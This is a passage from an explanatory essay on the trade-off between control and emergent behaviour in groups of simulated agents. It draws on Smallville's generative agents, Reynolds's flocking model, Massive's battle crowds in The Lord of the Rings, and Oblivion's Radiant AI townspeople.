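# Control and autonomy in groups of generative agents: what games and film crowds teach

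## What is traded when agents decide for themselves

A generative agent is a software character that makes decisions using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The character usually has a memory and makes its own plans. Developers place groups of these agents in games, simulated societies and ordinary work, and leave many of the choices to them. The practice has precedents going back decades. Game studios have filled their worlds with non-player characters (NPCs), which the computer controls, and film effects houses have staged battles with digital soldiers that choose their own moves.

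Characters who decide for themselves can behave in more varied and lifelike ways than characters who follow instructions, but their makers have less control over what happens. Nobody has yet found a general way to avoid this trade-off. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on language-model characters and found that 23 of them list the conflict between control and emergent behaviour as an open problem. Only weak evaluation, factual errors and slow responses came up more often.

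### Terms

Scripting means fixing in advance what a character does and in what order. One common tool is the finite state machine, a list of states (patrol, chase, flee) and the events that move a character between them. Another is the behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions.

Emergent behaviour is what a group does that no one wrote down, and it arises from the interaction of the members' rules or choices. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines the idea exactly for a system of small parts and a rule that governs how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of that system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting position, but only by simulation, which means working through the steps one after another.

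His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Nothing in the game is random, yet the only known way to find out what happens to the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, is to run it. It spreads, throws off debris and settles down after 1,103 steps. A developer can likewise know every rule in a game and still have to run it to learn what happens.

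Controllability is how reliably a developer can produce or prevent an outcome in the group as a whole. Naturalism is how self-motivated, varied and fitting the behaviour looks to an observer. In a user study in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of computer opponent. Nine picked the opponents that used a language model as planner as the most human-like, five picked those trained purely by trial and error, and one picked those that used behaviour trees. The sample is small, and none of the three kinds scored above the neutral midpoint for human-likeness.

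Autonomy is harder to define, because AI companies and researchers use different definitions of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability and operating environment. Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

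An agent is autonomous if it makes its own choices, even if those choices are easy to foresee. A character who always walks to the nearest food chooses for himself, though it is easy to predict where he will go next. Behavior can also be unpredictable without autonomy, as when a shopkeeper's greeting depends on a hidden die roll. The cells in the Game of Life make no choices either, but nobody can tell where the R pentomino will end up without running it.

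*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) holds that an agent can gain autonomy only if outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent, so a developer would have to give up some control. This is plainly true of moment-to-moment instructions, but less clearly true of limits set beforehand. A developer who locks a door restricts what a character can do without telling her what to do next.

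### A village with one loaf

Take an invented village with a baker, one loaf of bread and three hungry people: a smith, a weaver and a carter.

The developer first scripts the scene. At eight o'clock the baker puts the loaf on the counter. The smith comes in, pays and leaves with it. Five minutes later the weaver arrives, finds the counter empty and complains, and the carter goes to the inn.

Then the developer deletes the timetable and gives the agents goals. The three want to eat, and the baker wants money. Each of the three looks at the situation and chooses whether to buy, beg, share, steal, hit or wait.

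The last version keeps the goals and adds limits that the game enforces. The loaf changes hands only by sale or gift, nobody can hit anybody, and the baker stays at the counter until noon.

| Version | Can produce | Cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The same morning every day, with a complaint at 8.05 on which a writer can hang a quest | A sensible reaction if the player buys the loaf at 7.59; sharing, theft or anything else missing from the timetable |
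| Goals only | Begging, a loaf cut in three, a different person fed each day; also burglary, a brawl, a dead baker and no bread tomorrow | A guarantee that the weaver will be there at 8.05, or that the baker will live |
| Goals and limits | Begging, sharing, a different person fed each day | Theft, violence or a deserted shop; also the story in which the smith steals the loaf and is sorry for it |

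The village whose agents have only goals is open to cascades, in which one agent's act triggers another's and so on through the group. For example, the carter steals the loaf, the baker runs after him, and the weaver finds the shop empty and takes money from the till. Each acted sensibly given their situation. The well-known case from a real studio is the role-playing game *Oblivion*, whose townspeople had goals and few instructions for reaching them.

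The limits rule out that chain, along with some stories the developer might have liked, but they do not ensure that everyone eats. If the smith has the most money, he can buy the loaf every morning until the weaver starves, without breaking a rule. If the developer then forbids anyone to buy bread two days running, the smith can pay the carter to buy it for him. Limits on single acts do not guarantee an outcome for the group. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on language-model characters in live multiplayer games, cites earlier risk analysis for the related point that a collection of individually safe agents is not necessarily a safe system.

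### Counting the joint choices

The developer cannot check every case. Three hungry villagers with six possible acts each have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations in a single step, and a morning of ten steps can unfold in more than 10²³ ways.

Researchers who train several agents at once call one such combination a joint action. The number of joint actions is the product of the number of options each agent has:

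|A_joint| = |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |A_N|

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that N agents with ten options each have 10ᴺ joint actions. Ten agents therefore have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, at every step. A tester who checked one combination a second would need about 317 years to cover the first step, and the second step multiplies the number of combinations by ten billion again.

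Reducing each agent's options helps less than one might hope. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 possible combinations of actions. Halving each agent's options from ten to five cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 1,024, but still leaves far too many to read through.

The raw count overstates the problem. Most combinations are harmless, since it rarely matters what the smith does while the carter is asleep at the other end of the village, and testers can group similar cases. But they have to know which cases are similar, and with emergent behaviour they often learn that only from a run. Some limits don't need this testing. If the game's code allows the loaf to change hands only by sale or gift, that holds in all ten billion combinations without anyone inspecting them, but no comparably simple line of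 code ensures that everyone gets fed.

### Scripted and emergent game design

Game designers debated this trade-off well before language models. *Scripting Versus Emergence* (Sweetser and Wiles, 2005) groups the arguments under five headings: the effort of building a game, the effort of changing it, creative control, uncertainty and testing, and feedback to the player.

Their example for the first two is a gun and a window. In a scripted game, a bullet breaks a window because a programmer has linked that kind of gun to that window. The gun's code has to list everything the gun can affect, so programmers must update it for each new breakable object, and they may have to fix a bug in every copy of an object. In an emergent design, the bullet has properties such as heat or ballistic damage, glass is a material that responds to them, and a general table gives the result when they meet. The gun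 then works on every pane in the game, including those that level designers add later. The rules take a lot of planning and tuning at the start, but expanding the design afterwards takes little work, since a change to a type of object applies to every instance of it.

Scripted games give their writers more creative control. Writers can set the order of events and tell a particular story, which is difficult when they have defined only types of interaction. Testing is laborious in both designs. In a scripted game, the team must check each element separately because hand-made links are often inconsistent, but nothing unplanned happens. In an emergent game, events can be too numerous or subtle for the team to predict or even notice. Players of *Deus Ex* discovered that they could leave the map by sticking proximity mines to a wall and climbing them like a ladder, which the developers had not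 foreseen.

Outsiders tend to overlook feedback. A designer who knows what the player is supposed to do can easily signal success. When the player has a hundred possible approaches, she needs more help to tell whether hers is working, and the designer has less idea of what to show her.

Sweetser and Wiles concluded that scripting and emergence are two ends of one continuum, and that a good game sits somewhere between them, with the story and objectives hard-coded as boundaries within which the player can interact freely. Their argument rests on talks and essays by working designers. They didn't measure the drawbacks of either approach, so their comparison is best read as showing where the drawbacks lie, not how large they are. It also deals mostly with players and with objects such as panes of glass, which follow rules but have no goals. Characters with goals make choices of their own, which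 the designer also has to anticipate.

### How a generative agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into text. To make it act, programmers wrap it in ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the model's input, reads its output, keeps records between calls, and carries out actions.

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that gave generative agents their name. They put 25 characters into Smallville, a small town in the style of *The Sims*, and ran them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Each character began as a one-paragraph description of its job, temperament and acquaintances. The researchers explain in a footnote that describing agents as deciding or remembering is shorthand, not a claim of human-like agency.

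Each cycle starts with observation. The game server sends every agent a description of what is within its visual range, and the harness files each event as a dated sentence in a log, the memory stream. The log soon grows too long to show to the model in full, so the harness has to retrieve a few entries that fit the moment. It scores every memory on three counts:

score = recency + importance + relevance

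Recency decays by half a per cent for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is new: tidying a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The harness rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and puts the memories with the highest totals into the model's input. An old quarrel with scores of 0, 1 and 1 therefore ranks above this morning's toothbrushing with 1, 0 and 0.

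The agent reflects when enough important events have accumulated, which happens two or three times a day. The harness shows the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves material on each question, prompts the model for general conclusions that cite the supporting memories, and adds those conclusions to the log. When a student agent called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named the dormitory neighbour he passed most often if he had not reflected, but Maria, who shared his interest in research, if he had.

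Planning keeps an agent's day coherent. When the model was asked at each moment what the agent Klaus would do, it sent him to lunch at 12, again at 12.30 and again at 1. So the harness first has the model plan the day in five to eight broad pieces, then break these into hours, and the hours into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. At every step the harness also gives the model the newest observations, and the model outputs whether the agent should carry on or react. If the agent should react, the model rewrites the plan from that point.

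In the last stage, action, the model outputs a sentence such as "taking a short walk", which the game cannot execute. The harness therefore lists the places the agent knows and has the model pick one, then a room or corner within it. An ordinary path-finding routine walks the figure there. Turning a free-text intention into something the system can carry out is called action grounding.

In the best-known demonstration, Park and colleagues gave one agent, the café owner Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the event. Over two game days, Isabella invited customers and friends, and Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to come. By the end, Isabella and 12 of the other 24 agents knew about the party, and the researchers traced how each of the 12 had heard to a conversation in its log. Five of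 them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three named other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never added the party to their plans.

This is a strong result for naturalism, and the pattern of excuses is perhaps its most lifelike feature. One sentence produced a party that would otherwise have required scripting dozens of characters, but a developer who needed a particular guest there had no way to ensure it. If the plot had needed the painter Rajiv at the café at five o'clock, it would have failed, because he was busy with his upcoming show. The figures come from a single run, which took days and cost thousands of dollars, so they do not show how often the party would happen. Researchers have since reused the town with a newer model, as in *Infected Smallville* (2025), and built much larger societies.

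### What the language model changes

In older emergent games, rules could combine in ways that surprised their makers, but somebody had written each rule, such as those for mines and climbing. A villager with six possible actions could never perform a seventh. Park and colleagues describe this as the limit of all earlier methods of hand-written behaviour, because a character could not carry out a procedure that no one had coded. A language model has learned from descriptions of a vast range of human conduct, so a baker who runs on one may hold a raffle for the loaf, sell it on credit or organise a petition about the price of flour, even if nobody at the studio thought of it. The figure of ten billion combinations assumed that each agent chose from a list of ten options, but agents that act through free text have no fixed list, so their combinations can't be counted this way.

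Agents that decide for themselves can also show tendencies that no developer chose. The Smallville agents were too agreeable, which Park and colleagues attribute to the training that makes a model polite and helpful. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event, and over time she adopted other people's interests. In one project surveyed by Mian and colleagues, short personality descriptions could not cover every situation, and the model filled the gaps with violence that nobody intended. Tests are also harder to repeat than in the Game of Life, which always gives the same result from the same start. A small change in the text a model receives can alter its answer, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

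A game can still prevent a character from doing what it intends, but Smallville enforced few such limits. The shops closed at five, but nothing kept agents out, and they occasionally walked in afterwards. Others entered an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, when it had room for only one. Park and colleagues suggested adding such norms to the description of the place, for instance by calling it a "one-person bathroom". The agent would then have more information but would still decide whether to enter, whereas a lock would keep it out however the model interpreted the description.

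## Local rules: how soldiers in film battles choose their moves

The most direct way to control a group is to write the rules each member follows. The developer decides what one agent notices and how it responds, makes many copies, and lets them interact. Computer animators have worked this way since the 1980s, first with birds and later with armies. Because they wrote every rule themselves, they could trace the cause when a crowd simulation went wrong. This is much harder with a language model.

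### Reynolds's flocking model

Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path (*Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, 1987). He argued that scripting every path would be tedious, and that an animator would struggle to prevent collisions in every frame or to change the whole flock's course afterwards. So he gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules about nearby flockmates: avoid hitting them, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. Programmers now usually call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion.

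Each rule produces a steering vector, an arrow that gives the direction and size of a change in velocity. In the simplest version of the model, the program multiplies each arrow by a weight and adds the results:

steering = w₁ × separation + w₂ × alignment + w₃ × cohesion

Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity minus the boid's own, and cohesion is their average position minus the boid's own. Separation is the sum of arrows pointing away from each neighbour. Each arrow's length is commonly one divided by the distance to that neighbour, so closer neighbours count for more.

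Suppose a boid at the point (0, 0) is flying east with velocity (1, 0). Two neighbours are ahead of it, at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and both are flying north-east with velocity (1, 1). Cohesion is (2, 0), alignment is (0, 1) and separation is (−0.8, 0). If all three weights are 1, the sum is (1.2, 1), so the boid speeds up to join the others and turns north. If the animator triples the weight on separation, the sum becomes (−0.4, 1), so the boid still turns north but slows down. At a weight of 2.5, separation and cohesion cancel, and the boid only turns.

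Cancelling is harmless here, but if the rules are simply added together, two minor ones could also outweigh the one that prevents a crash. Reynolds therefore ranked his rules, with collision avoidance first, and capped each boid's acceleration so that it would change course smoothly.

No term in the formula describes the flock as a whole, and there is no leader or planned shape. Many viewers still recognised the result immediately as a flock, although Reynolds conceded that its success was hard to measure objectively. He compared the animator's new job to that of a theatre director, who affects the performance only through instructions to the actors. At first he enjoyed not knowing what a simulation would do, but he enjoyed it less as deadlines approached, and he complained that the boids seemed to "have a mind of their own".

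### An agent in Massive

According to *Massive Attack* (Macavinta, 2003), the director Peter Jackson asked the programmer Stephen Regelous in 1996 for software to stage the battles in *The Lord of the Rings*. One scene in the prologue needed about 70,000 fighters. Regelous wrote Massive at the effects company Weta Digital and later sold it to other studios. The program is proprietary, so for *High-Level Control of Agent-based Crowds by means of General Constraints*, Jacka (2009) pieced together much of its design from published descriptions and his own use of it.

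An agent in Massive has senses, a brain and a library of movements. To let it see, the program draws a simplified picture of the scene from the agent's position and feeds the pixels to its brain. Each agent also gives off a sound particular to its type, so nearby agents can tell what it is and which direction the sound comes from. Balachandran, who built a tank battle in Massive, explains in *Battle Simulation* (2007) that sight takes much more computing than sound, so animators keep it for situations that call for a precise reaction. An agent has no view of the battle as a whole and responds only to what it senses.

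A soldier's brain is a network of nodes that an animator connects on screen. Together the nodes form if-then rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A man of 1.8 metres, for example, might be tall to a degree of 0.6, whereas ordinary logic would require someone to choose the exact height at which a man becomes tall. The truer a rule's condition is, the more strongly the rule takes effect, so a soldier's behaviour can change gradually as an enemy approaches. A typical soldier in the films had 7,000 to 8,000 nodes, which made up 2,000 to 3,000 rules.

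Regelous rejected artificial neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training, because they would have given him less control, as he explained in the vfxblog interview *Massive’s Stephen Regelous on future AI, competition and a Massive app?* (2016). If a director wanted the soldiers to lift their feet higher, the studio would have to retrain the networks, whereas an animator could change a fuzzy rule at once. Generative agents lack this convenience, so the researchers who made the over-polite Smallville characters had no "politeness" node to turn down.

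The brain's output goes to the motion tree, a chart of which movements can follow which. Most of the movements are short motion-capture clips of real performers, which the program can blend. It can combine recordings of a walk on level ground, on the steepest climb and on the steepest descent to produce a walk for any slope in between. In VFX Voice's *Massive Is on the Gallop Again* (2017), Regelous described a library for a horse and rider that came from about 180 recorded actions.

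In Massive, the agent selects an action and the recorded steps move it forward, which keeps the movement natural. Other crowd software often moved a dot across the ground first and then fitted a walking figure to it. Massive's library of recorded movements also limits what a soldier can do. A soldier can duck, stab and fall in many combinations, but it cannot kneel and surrender unless somebody has supplied those movements.

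To make an army, an animator builds one master agent and copies it with variations in things like arm length and aggression.

### One fuzzy decision

A soldier with only two rules is enough to show the arithmetic. Its first input is the distance d to the nearest enemy in metres, and its second is the number n of comrades within two metres. The animator defines two fuzzy statements:

near = 1 − d/20, or 0 if the enemy is more than 20 metres away

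crowded = n/10, or 1 if there are more than ten comrades

The rules are "if an enemy is near, attack" and "if it is crowded and no enemy is near, move away". Jacka gives the usual way to combine fuzzy statements: "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. We can place one copy of the soldier in the front rank and another in the rear.

| | Front rank | Rear rank |
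|---|---|---|
| Distance to enemy | 4 m | 16 m |
| Comrades within two metres | 6 | 9 |
| Near | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Crowded | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Strength of "attack" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Strength of "move away" | min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8 |

The program then has to turn the two strengths into a single movement. One standard method, the centre of area, takes a weighted average of the possible speeds:

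speed = Σ u × m(u) / Σ m(u)

Here u is a possible speed in metres per second, positive towards the enemy, and m(u) is how well that speed fits the active rules. Suppose a speed of 2 fits "attack" fully (1) and a speed of 1 fits it half as well (0.5), while −2 and −1 fit "move away" to the same degrees. A speed's fit to a rule is capped at the rule's strength. For the front-rank soldier, "attack" has a strength of 0.8, so the fit of the faster advance drops from 1 to 0.8 and that of the slower one stays at 0.5. "Move away" has a strength of 0.2, so the fits of both retreating speeds drop to 0.2.

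speed = (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 / 1.7 ≈ 0.9

The front-rank soldier advances at about 0.9 metres per second. The soldier in the rear has the same brain, which contains no rule about fear, but the strengths are reversed, so it retreats at the same speed. Massive also lets animators have the agent choose one option instead of averaging them, in which case the first soldier attacks and the second leaves.

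### The soldiers who ran for the hills

For the first test battle, Regelous set 1,000 silver soldiers against 1,000 golden ones. Several hundred soldiers ran away towards the distant hills. Fontana retells this result in *And cut! Brave Lord of the Rings warriors running away*, drawing on Regelous's description in a making-of film.

In the popular version of the story they were too clever to fight. Boing Boing's *Flocking CGI orcs are too smart to stand and fight* quotes Richard Taylor, the head of Weta Workshop: "We could not make their computers stupid enough to not run away." Regelous rejected this explanation in the making-of film. The soldiers only had the responses that his team had given them, he said, and self-preservation was not one of them. Fontana lists three instructions that caused the trouble:

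- In a crowd, look for more space.
- Run until you find an enemy to fight.
- If in doubt, follow your friends.

All three are reasonable. Soldiers who ignore crowding would pile up, soldiers who don't run would never reach the battle, and soldiers who take no notice of their comrades would not look much like an army. Combined, the rules emptied part of the field:

1. Both armies run forward, because nobody has an enemy to fight yet.
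2. The front ranks meet and stop to fight, while those behind keep running and press up against them.
3. A soldier in the crush cannot reach an enemy and has comrades on every side. It looks for space, finds it behind its own army, and turns round.
4. It still has nobody to fight, so it runs. There are no enemies in that direction, so it never stops.
5. Neighbours without a clear course of their own follow it.

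A brief crush is enough to set a soldier running. After a few strides it has enough room, but the second rule keeps it running, and it can't see an enemy behind it. Under the third rule, its wrong turn then spreads from soldier to soldier.

According to Fontana, the team fixed the problem by changing the priorities of the instructions. For example, if the animator multiplies the strength of the two-rule soldier's "move away" rule by one eighth, it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in the rear rank. That is below the 0.2 for "attack", so the rear-rank soldier advances at 0.5 metres per second instead of retreating. The front-rank soldier also advances faster than before, at 1.5 metres per second.

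But the new weight barely slows the retreat of a soldier 25 metres from the nearest enemy. "Attack" has a strength of zero at that distance, so the average contains only retreating speeds. With nine comrades around it, the soldier now retreats at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1.6. A lower weight helps only when another rule produces a different movement. This soldier needs an extra rule, such as one that turns it towards the sound of fighting.

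Regelous gave vfxblog a similar but shorter explanation. He said that he had not thought to put something in the agents' brains, which he did not name, and that everyone was wrong to say they were too smart to fight. This differs a little from Fontana's version, in which all the rules were there but in the wrong order. The two accounts are compatible, because either a low priority for seeking space or a rule for finding the battle again would have kept soldiers on the field.

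### How the retellings differ

The test and the flight are well attested, but accounts of how many soldiers fled vary widely. Regelous told Macavinta of "several guys running for the hills". Jacka quotes Jackson recalling about 2,000 soldiers fighting in the foreground while about fifty fled behind them. A reader's post in Slashdot's *Massive Two Towers Battle*, a discussion of a magazine article on the software, describes several thousand characters fighting and "a small contingent" running away. The article was apparently Dan Koeppel's in *Popular Science* in December 2002, which NZ On Screen's *Stephen Regelous* also quotes. Fontana's figure of several hundred is the highest, but it comes from a translated article, and the translation may have changed the wording.

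The accounts also disagree about the cause. According to the Slashdot passage, nobody programmed the soldiers to flee and it just happened. The desertion itself wasn't programmed, but the rules that produced it were. Jackson called the soldiers "smart guys", though he was telling the story as a joke. A trade report in BTL News about an animation panel is closer to Regelous's account. In that report, a few fighters at the back appeared to be "turning chicken" because they were instructed to fight anyone they met and otherwise to run.

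Randy Cook, who led the animation department, gave another version in fxguide's *Artists in action* shortly before the second film opened in December 2002. He said some warriors were facing exactly away from the enemy when the simulation ran, and they raced off the screen as if the best route were all the way round their simulated world. Cook may have been describing a different test or remembering the same one differently. In his version too, the warriors didn't need to be clever to run away, since an order to charge and a wrong starting direction were enough.

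Taylor's version is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. According to Boing Boing, he called fleeing soldiers the biggest problem of the first two years, whereas Regelous placed the incident in the first battle they ran. Taylor was also further from the software. In *Imagining Middle-Earth for The Lord of the Rings*, published in *American Cinematographer*, Magid (2001) lists the responsibilities of Taylor's workshop as design, make-up effects, armour and weapons, creatures and miniatures. The article quotes Cook joking about the Orcs' "artificial stupidity" but doesn't mention soldiers running away.

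Regelous is the best source on the cause, because he wrote the program and built the test. Neither of his two accounts, given years apart, involves fear or a calculation of the odds. The exact set of three rules is less certain because it comes from Fontana's retelling, although the panel in BTL News independently supports the instruction to run until an enemy appears.

### Typical conduct and the group's outcome

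Weights are good at setting how an agent typically behaves. Animators who use Massive build high-level settings into an agent and adjust them for each shot. Regelous told VFX Voice that these can include how likely a rider is to fight, or how likely a horse is to walk, trot or canter. A small crew can therefore direct a very large cast. BTL News reported that for the first *Chronicles of Narnia* film, ten people at the effects house Rhythm & Hues, only one of whom had used Massive before, animated more than 455,000 characters in 132 shots.

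Local rules also tend to fail in a lifelike way. Regelous told vfxblog that he modelled the agents on natural processes so that mistakes would look natural rather than like glitches, and that "happy accidents" happened all the time. For example, people who saw the deserters took them for frightened or sensible men. This makes the crowd look more natural, but it can hide faults, because an animator who would notice a soldier walking through a wall may accept one running away as a realistic detail.

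The group's outcome is much harder to set. Jacka observes that a change to the rules of a single agent acting alone has fairly predictable effects, but that this stops being true once even a small group interacts. "Follow your friends" shows why. Suppose 50 soldiers turn back for lack of space, and each deserter draws away r others on average, who each draw away r more. If r is below 1 and the army is large, the expected number of deserters is

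total = 50 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, 100 soldiers leave. At 0.8, 250 leave, and at 0.9, 500 leave. The rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would hardly show in a single soldier, but it doubles the size of the flight. If r reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and the flight may spread until the army runs out of soldiers. The value of r depends on how tightly the ranks are packed, how many comrades each soldier can see and how many of those comrades are undecided. No node in the soldier's brain contains it, so the animator finds it by running the battle.

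Directors often ask for specific outcomes, such as the left flank breaking when the hero arrives or a whole regiment crossing a line before the camera turns. The soldiers cannot aim for these outcomes because, as Jacka notes, they have no knowledge of the story. Regelous told Macavinta that it was possible to rig a fight, though nobody had done so. Fixing the winner of each duel still does not determine when the flank breaks. Animators can keep adjusting the rules and rerunning the scene, or they can add tools that steer the crowd as a whole, such as arrows painted on the terrain for agents to follow.

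Film-makers can use this trial and error because the audience sees only the run they keep. Regelous told vfxblog that with finished agents, a studio can complete a shot in a day and perhaps try it a couple of times. If half the army deserts, the animators change a weight and run the battle again. Game developers can't discard a bad run this way, because the player is already taking part in the first one.

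## Goals without methods: the townspeople of Oblivion

*The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006) is a role-playing game by the American studio Bethesda. The player explores a fantasy province with about 1,000 non-player characters, who have homes, jobs and daily routines. Bethesda called the system behind those routines Radiant AI. In *Morrowind*, the previous game in the series, one townsman walked back and forth near his house and never went inside, as Chris McMullen recalls in The Escapist's *Oblivion NPCs Brought Their World to Life*. Bethesda wanted the people in *Oblivion* to go home, get hungry and do something about it, without a separate script for each.

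Game Informer's *The Elder Scrolls IV Oblivion* (2004), a cover story based on a studio visit, reported that designers would give every character a schedule of goals without specifying how to achieve them. A peasant who wanted food would probably buy it if he had money. If he was broke, he might hunt, and the guards might come after him for poaching. He might also steal food, perhaps from the player.

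This is the same situation as in the village with one loaf, but with 1,000 people. Mistakes also do more harm than in a film battle, because the player may have spent hours working towards a meeting with a character who is already dead.

### Packages and schedules

The basic unit of Radiant AI is the package, an instruction that tells a character what kind of thing to do, where and when. UESP's *Mod File Format/PACK*, a technical reference from the fan-run Unofficial Elder Scrolls Pages, lists 12 types, including these four:

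- Travel sends a character to a place.
- Find makes him look for a person or thing and deal with it.
- Eat makes him get food and eat it.
- UseItemAt makes him use a particular item in a particular place, such as a rake in a garden.

Designers can add options to a package, so that the character always sneaks, rides a horse, or locks the doors when he finishes. They can also attach a schedule and conditions, such as "only after the player has finished this quest". The game goes through each character's list of packages from the top and picks the first one whose schedule and conditions both fit.

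An invented blacksmith might have this list:

| Package | Schedule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the chapel | Any time | The town is under attack |
| Eat at the inn | Noon to 2 p.m. | None |
| UseItemAt, with a hammer at the forge | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | None |
| Sleep at home | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | None |
| Wander near home | Any time | None |

At noon, the smith is scheduled for both lunch and work. Lunch is higher on the list, so he goes to the inn. If the designer swapped the two, the smith would work until six and miss lunch every day.

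So far this timetable is much like a script, but the character has freedom in how he carries out each package. According to UESP's *Find Package*, a character told to find something searches the area around a location, lists the targets there and "activates" each one. He picks up an object, opens a container, sits in a chair or attacks a creature. If the target is a person, he talks to her, or fights her if he dislikes her. A designer can therefore send one villager to find another without deciding whether they will talk or one will kill the other.

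Eat works in a similar way. In *AI help*, a thread on a game-modding forum, one modder says that a character first eats any food he is carrying. If he has none, he buys some from a merchant, or steals it if he has no money and little respect for the law. If he can do none of these, he usually just stands there. The part about buying is doubtful, but the rest fits what players have seen.

Designers could still direct a character closely when they needed to. In April 2006, a player on the wiki for the game's editing tools asked how to send a character to any of eight places. Kurt Kuhlmann, a designer at Bethesda, replied in UESP's *Talk:AI Package* (2006) that the player could point one package at an invisible marker and move the marker, or write eight packages with different conditions. He said of the markers, "we use them everywhere". Some trips that looked like a character's own choice therefore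 happened because a designer had moved a marker.

The game simulates all this in detail only near the player. For example, it does not usually load the inside of a dungeon when she is far away. Elsewhere it tracks more roughly where people are and what their schedules require, since simulating 1,000 people step by step would have been too much for the computers of 2006.

### Aggression, confidence and responsibility

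Two characters with the same package can carry it out differently because of their personal settings, most of which run from 0 to 100. Aggression sets how readily a character starts a fight, confidence sets whether he stays to fight or runs away, and responsibility sets whether he respects the law. The game also tracks disposition, which is how much one character likes another.

In PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs*, Bacon_, who makes popular *Oblivion* videos, explained how these combine. The townsman Ontus Vanin is slightly more aggressive than most people. He also dislikes members of the Mages Guild, more so the higher their rank. Neither trait alone would make him attack the player, but together they probably will if she becomes head of the guild and meets him in the street without having made an effort to befriend him.

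According to Bacon_, any character with a Responsibility score of 30 or less will steal what he needs to complete a package. A character with a score of 31 will not, whereas the fuzzy rules in Massive would have made him only slightly more honest than one with 30. A threshold is easy for a designer to understand, but a small error in the score can turn an honest character into a potential thief.

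Game Informer listed four personal settings for each character (the fourth was energy level), so 1,000 characters had about 4,000 values that could be set wrong.

### A fatal lunch

One of Bacon_'s videos shows Ohtimbar, a junior member of the Fighters Guild, complaining to an innkeeper about harsh policing in town. He then crouches, creeps to a nearby table and steals some food while its owner protests. He eats it calmly, continues the conversation, steals more and sneaks off.

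Ohtimbar's responsibility is 0, which Bacon_ thinks was probably an accident. The rest follows from the rules:

1. Ohtimbar's schedule reaches a mealtime, and the game selects his Eat package.
2. He has no food with him, so he has to get some.
3. His responsibility is below the threshold, so he takes food that belongs to someone else.
4. If someone reports the theft, the game puts a bounty on him.
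5. A guard confronts him. The player could choose to go to jail at this point, but other characters cannot, so Ohtimbar must pay or resist arrest.
6. If he doesn't have enough gold, he resists, and the guards may kill him.

Ohtimbar gets away in the video, but other characters have been caught. McMullen once watched one crouch and pick someone's pocket in full view, and a guard ran the thief through with a sword. McMullen assumed the thief was hungry and broke, and years later he found this confirmed on a wiki.

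No designer decided that the penalty for stealing lunch should be death. Someone gave guards the power to collect fines, someone else left out jail for ordinary characters, and a third decision or mistake made Ohtimbar a thief. As with the soldiers who ran for the hills, each rule makes sense alone. A designer who wants to keep him alive can break the chain in several places, though each change has side effects:

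| Change | Likely result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise his responsibility to 31 | He stops stealing | Without food, he may stand in the inn doing nothing |
| Put food in his pockets | He eats his own lunch | Someone has to make sure that he never runs out |
| Give him gold | He can pay the fine | He still steals, and repeated fines use up the money |
| Let him go to jail | He survives the arrest | He is missing from any quest that needs him |
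| Make him impossible to kill | He survives the guards | He may get up and start the same fight again |

Putting food in his pockets is probably the best choice, because it removes the reason for the theft without changing his character. But if another package sends him to find a book or a sword that he doesn't own, he will still steal it.

### How good is the evidence for the famous failures?

Much of Radiant AI's reputation is based on stories about test versions that the public never played. Some of the stories come from people who worked on the game, while others have no known origin.

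The story of the dead skooma dealer is among the best attested because Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on *Oblivion*, told it himself. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes him at length. In one quest, the player can meet a merchant who sells skooma, an addictive drug in the game. During testing, the merchant was dead by the time the player reached him. Customers from the local skooma den had run out of the drug and were killing him to get more. The Escapist reprints the same quotation, so the two articles count as a single piece of evidence.

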